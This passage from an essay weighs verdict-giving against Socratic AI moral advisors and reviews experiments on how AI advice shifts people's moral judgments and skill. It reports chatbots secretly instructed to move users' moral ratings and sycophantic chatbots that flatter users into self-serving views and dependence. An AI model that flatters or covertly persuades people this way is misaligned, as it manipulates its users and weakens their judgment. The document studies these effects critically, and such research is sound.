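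Ruth noticed the problem, described it and chose to accept the advice. She has probably done the right thing, and it fits the way she once ranked her values. If Martin asks her why, she can say that honesty comes first for her, but she may not be able to say why it should come first here or why he deserved a day to explain himself. A month later she finds that a junior colleague has claimed for a taxi ride that never happened, to make up for a real fare the firm refused to refund. Ruth can't tell whether this is the same sort of case, so she asks the advisor again.

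Suppose Ruth had used a Socratic assistant instead. It asks what she thinks she should do, and she says she would rather stay out of it. It then asks how she knows the dinner didn't happen, whether Martin could have written down the wrong date, and whether she would stay quiet if she disliked him. Ruth admits that she would report someone she disliked and that she can't yet rule out a mistake. After forty minutes, she decides to ask Martin about the claim and to report it if he can't explain it.

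She does the same thing as in the first version, but now she can tell Martin why. She gave him a chance to explain because he might have made a mistake, and she reported him because she would have reported anyone else. She can also apply the distinction between a mistake and a deception to the taxi claim, which is clearly a deception, and then consider whether the firm's refusal excuses it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the first advisor, which gave no reasons. If it had said that Martin might have got the date wrong, Ruth could have understood and remembered that, as she might if a friend had said it. The Socratic conversation might also have gone badly. Ruth could have answered that everybody pads their expenses, that the firm can afford it, and that she would keep quiet about anyone. The assistant could question whether everybody pads their expenses, but if Ruth held her ground,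 a neutral assistant couldn't tell her she was wrong.

### What the Socratic design gives up

The most obvious drawback of talking through a decision with an AI advisor is the time it takes. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor partly for people shopping in a supermarket, where forty minutes of questions about a box of eggs would be far too long. Lara worried in 2021 that the dialogue would be slow because software missed so much of what people meant. Chatbots now converse fluently, so most of the remaining delay is the user's own thinking, and removing that would defeat the purpose of the dialogue.

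Making an assistant Socratic reduces its power to correct people. It can point out a bias or a contradiction, but the user decides what to do about it, and her values may be consistent and still bad. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would have filters against the worst recommendations. Lara answers that requiring consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts would rule out many moral positions. He accepts that several incompatible ones would remain, and thinks this is good for autonomy.

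People who don't want to reflect are the hardest to help. Lara admits that the assistant's questioning may confuse and discourage users, and that it will suit those who share, to some extent, Socrates's view that an unexamined life is not worth living. The people who most need to examine their values may be the least likely to use it. A plain recommendation might do more for them, and certainly for the people their decisions affect, such as Martin, who needs a fair hearing whether or not Ruth has thought about why he should get one.

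Liu and colleagues suggest that an advisor that gives verdicts might work better in a hospital. Doctors are often short of time, and medical ethics already has four widely accepted principles: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A doctor's own moral outlook also matters less, because she is supposed to act on her profession's principles. Liu and colleagues still warn that doctors who relied on the advisor too much could lose moral skill.

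### Who answers for the decision?

Whichever advisor Ruth uses, she is the one who reports Martin. Liu and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he has already half chosen the answer by choosing that priest, and he still has to decide whether to follow the advice. They argue that nobody can pass responsibility for a decision to an AI advisor either. If people can hand over their reasoning and still be responsible for the result, this is consistent with their claim that the advisor makes its users heteronomous. But those users may then have to answer for a decision they can't defend.

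Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Blame It on the AI?* (2022). They set out conditions for moral responsibility, based largely on Aristotle, and find that AI moral advisors don't meet them, so a person can't shed responsibility by using one. They add that an advisor could even increase its user's responsibility, because she can't plead ignorance of circumstances she has learned about from it.

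In *Against Moral Deference* (2026), Yang uses this kind of argument to answer Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who fear that AI will erode practical wisdom even if it becomes technically perfect. Yang argues that because AI can't bear responsibility, people have a decisive incentive to keep the final say, and that they can learn from cases where they and the AI disagree. But people can have an incentive to think and still not do it, as when they sign binding contracts without reading them.

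Mühlhoff (2026) offers a more practical test in *From delegation to moral abdication*. He asks how much judgment a user delegates to a language model and how much control she keeps over the knowledge behind the answer. His two case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts by public authorities, but his standard can easily be extended to private dilemmas. Users should judge independently and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. When they can't, delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication. When Ruth followed the verdict-giving advisor, she knew the facts about the dinner and was willing to answer for the report, but she had no justification of her own.

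Martin has a stake in this too. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that when a decision threatens someone's fundamental interests, especially life or liberty, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for it. Dignity is central to Kant's ethics, and Mudd's article on AI ethics, "Beyond Technocentrism" (2026, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), takes up Kant's humanism. Losing a job is less serious than losing one's liberty, but if Martin asked Ruth why she had reported him and she could only say that her advisor had recommended it, he would have reason to feel that nobody had really considered his case.

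## What has been measured about AI advice and moral judgment?

The argument so far has relied heavily on fictional cases like Ruth and Martin's. Researchers have also run experiments on AI moral advice, many of them published in 2025 or 2026, and most of these measure changes of opinion. Someone who decides after talking to a chatbot that a lie was permissible has changed her opinion, but she may have reasoned well or badly in doing so. To test whether people lose skill, researchers would have to let them use an advisor for some time, take it away, and see whether they handled new cases worse than people who had never had one.

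### Do people want the advice?

An AI advisor can weaken people's moral skill only if they use it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4, now an old model, answer the dilemmas in Appiah's style. They then randomly divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas. The first group saw no answers and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second group read Appiah's and GPT-4's answers, labelled by source, and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third group read the answers without labels and preferred GPT-4's in 53.7 per cent of cases.

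Meincke and colleagues accept that part of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may come from a change in the question, rather than from people warming to AI once they see what it can do. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which answer was more useful. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that knowing the source reduces preference for the AI's answers by about seven percentage points. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar bias in experiments with 230 people and two even older models. Participants agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from an AI, whether or not they really did.

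People also seem to want something other than agreement from an advisor. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw three chatbots reply to eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite option. When deciding whom to ask, participants picked the third chatbot most often, in 40 per cent of choices. This is somewhat at odds with the fear that users will only accept advice they like. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the opposite one, and choosing an advisor in a survey had no real consequences for them.

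The same participants were wary of giving up control. They rejected all three advisors in 12 per cent of choices when the task was to consult one, and in 38 per cent when the advisor would act on their behalf.

### Does it change their judgments?

AI advice changes people's moral judgments, and the change can last for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, as a deontologist would, and the other from consequences, as a utilitarian would. The 124 participants judged twenty dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

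Ten of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that brings about a better outcome overall, and ten describe a similar act that doesn't. Suppose a participant rejects five of the ten harmful acts that improve the outcome and nine of the ten that don't. Her utilitarian score measures how much the outcome matters to her. It is the share she rejects in the second group minus the share she rejects in the first, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Her deontological score is the share she rejects in the first group divided by one minus her utilitarian score, which is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A high deontological score means she tends to reject harm whatever it achieves.

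Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, with no chatbot to consult, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. This experiment had no group without AI, but repeating the test would not explain why two groups that started out alike moved apart. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone, and it found similar immediate effects.

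In the second experiment, the rule-based chatbot also changed people's views on subjects that the chatbots had not discussed. It strengthened their deontological leanings, which made them less favourable to ten of eleven proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and compulsory military service. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

None of this measures skill, because the scores record only which way a person leans. A careful deontologist could get the same score as a careless one. Lyu and colleagues think the lasting shifts show that people internalised the arguments rather than going along with them. That is plausible, since nobody was pressing them at the retest. But participants had already answered the same dilemmas twice and may have remembered their last answers. The scores also don't show whether people kept the reasons or only the verdicts,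 so we can't tell whether they understood the arguments or deferred to the advice.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found lasting shifts in moral judgments of more ordinary cases too. They asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

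When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts were still present about two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations, but this control isn't perfect, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway and the neutral scenarios started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was weak and inconsistent. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed that it was trying to persuade them.

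These chatbots were built to push people in one direction. An ordinary advisor need not do that, and its effects might be smaller or cancel out across cases.

### Would a human have had the same effect?

People often change each other's moral opinions, so testing whether AI poses a particular worry requires a comparison with human influence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. Their 165 participants, in Russia, answered eighteen dilemmas resembling the trolley problem, where sacrificing one person would save several. Some answered alone. Others answered on a video call after hearing several of six actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answer. The rest first heard what they took to be an AI but was actually a researcher playing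 recordings in a robotic voice. This supposed AI either gave bare answers or added a sentence or two of justification. On the twelve dilemmas that tested conformity, the actors and the supposed AI contradicted the majority view in that population.

People conformed most to the human majority (1.12 on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity), slightly less to the AI that gave reasons (1.23), and least to the AI that gave none (1.56). A brief justification thus made one AI almost as influential as a group of people. This complicates the view that an advisor protects its user's autonomy by giving reasons, because although reasons let a user check a verdict, here they mostly helped persuade people to accept an unpopular one.

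In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over a video of ChatGPT arguing against the answer each had just given to two trolley dilemmas. In one, a person can save five people by diverting the trolley towards one, and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge. About 32 per cent reversed their judgment in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. The older group reversed somewhat more often than the students, though the difference was not statistically significant. Older people with lower scores on a cognitive test were more likely to reverse their judgment about the footbridge. People who had found the decision hard also reversed more often, but general trust in AI made no difference.

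No group heard the same arguments from a human, so this result may have nothing to do with AI and doesn't establish that weaker reasoners defer to it. Only nine of the older participants had ever used a chatbot, compared with 47 of the students, so the effects of age are also hard to separate from those of unfamiliarity with chatbots.

The longest of these studies, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, followed 62 American cadets in a military course. For three months they worked with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets in simulated missions. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they could spare soldiers or civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people in total, to sacrificing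 all the civilians, which would kill four million. The cadets chose once on their own and again after their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths.

Thirty cadets moved towards the advice, 20 advised by a robot and 10 by a human, nearly the same proportion of each group. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the thirty, 28 changed their answer again, and about half ended up exactly where they had started. Tossell and colleagues conclude that isolated prompts from an AI can't be relied on to change people's moral priorities permanently. But the cadets moved back only after hearing advice to protect civilians, which they had leaned towards at the start. In the chatbot experiments, nobody argued the other side after the conversation, and the shifts lasted.

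Cadets described themselves as simply obeying in at most 8 per cent of their written explanations. In most, they appealed to the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians, or the fact that soldiers had signed up to fight. People can come up with such reasons after they decide, but these explanations don't look like blind deference.

### Flattery and dependence

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Across eleven models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In one, which their 2025 preprint describes in detail, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering chatbot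 rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This evidence supports the fear of "cheerleading" much better than the fear of deskilling. After a single conversation, people had a worse, or at least more self-serving, view of their own conflict, but that doesn't show that they had become worse at judging conflicts. Everyone in the live experiment also talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing to make amends or the other one made them more willing.

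*Who's in Charge?* shows how often people hand over moral judgments to AI outside the laboratory. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. In between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations, users systematically outsourced their moral judgment, saying things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Milder cases were more common. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk that the user would end up with false beliefs, borrowed value judgments, or actions at odds with their own values.

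The researchers found no conversation in which a user had visibly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. They did find people who had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). The lack of visible cases of adopted values is hard to interpret, because a user who has adopted someone else's values may never notice, let alone come back to say so. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Participants in the flattery experiments similarly preferred the chatbot that did them less good.

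The paper distinguishes these harms from deskilling. It holds that someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no worse off. Losing a skill, on this view, disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Moral skill clearly meets that condition, but the study examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't show whether anyone's moral skill was declining.

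### Judging without the aid

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), by Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, covers 937 papers on technologies from television to chatbots. Of these, 584 were empirical, but only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with modern AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. On moral deskilling, Žnidarič and colleagues found mostly conceptual work, beginning with Vallor's papers of 2013 and 2015. The one empirical study they describe on the subject, set in a classroom, found only a modest link between AI and students' development. They were looking for evidence of harm, so they had every reason to include a good demonstration of moral deskilling if they had found one. However, their searches ended in August 2025, before most of the experiments above appeared.

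None of those experiments measured unaided moral judgment after prolonged use of a moral advisor. Lyu and colleagues tested people without the chatbot, but after only one round of discussion. The cadets made their first choice in the war dilemma unaided, after three months with an assistant. But that assistant had helped with intelligence and targets, not moral questions, and the study had no earlier test and no group without an assistant for comparison.

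Medicine offers a more direct test of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel, comparing colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

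If the software caused this, even experts can lose part of a skill within months. But the study compared results before and after without random assignment, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change might explain the fall. Prospective trials such as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which considers doctors with different levels of experience, are better suited to separating deskilling from such changes.

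The result applies only partly to moral advice. The colonoscopy software points things out to doctors, so it takes over noticing, while people who bring a dilemma to a chatbot mainly hand over the judging. Colonoscopy is a closer analogy for apps that prompt people to call their mothers than for advisors that answer questions. Doctors also use this skill all day at work, whereas even heavy chatbot users will settle many small moral questions without one.

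Education may be a better guide, because students also ask for help with problems they have already been given. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis by Wang and Fan in which ChatGPT improved learning overall. Performance tended to suffer when students used it for a long time or let it replace their own thinking. This pattern fits the distinction between verdicts and questions fairly well, though it comes from schoolwork.

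Researchers can't simply repeat the colonoscopy study for ethics, because people disagree about many moral verdicts, while an adenoma is either there or not. But they could still test some parts of moral skill without settling those disagreements, such as whether people notice that a third person stands to be hurt, treat like cases alike, and change their minds when a relevant fact changes. To test the warning fairly directly, they could measure these abilities after several months in three groups, one using an advisor that gives verdicts, one using a Socratic assistant and one using neither.

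### Could an advisor improve moral skill?

None of the experiments described here gave people a Socratic assistant and then tested how well they reasoned without it. The scoping review left out benefits by design, so it doesn't show whether such an assistant improves reasoning either. This evidence therefore gives no more support to Lara's hope that people would decide better after using such an assistant than to Vallor's fear.

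Some of the results are ambiguous. A pensioner who changes her mind about the footbridge after reading ChatGPT's arguments may have learned something, or may have been unable to think of a reply. The link with lower cognitive scores suggests that some people could not think of one. The people who took a rule-based way of thinking from the dilemmas to questions of public policy did apply something to new cases, as Hills says moral understanding requires. But they applied whatever their chatbot had been programmed to argue, and became generally reluctant to approve new policies, whether these expanded or restricted freedoms.

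The most encouraging finding from the flattery experiments comes from an exploratory analysis. Cheng and colleagues found that the non-flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's perspective, more often than the flattering one did. They suggest that this may be why its users were more willing to make amends. Someone who learned to consider the other person's perspective habitually would have gained a moral skill, but in these conversations the chatbot brought it up, and the experiment did not follow users into later conflicts to see whether they would do so themselves.
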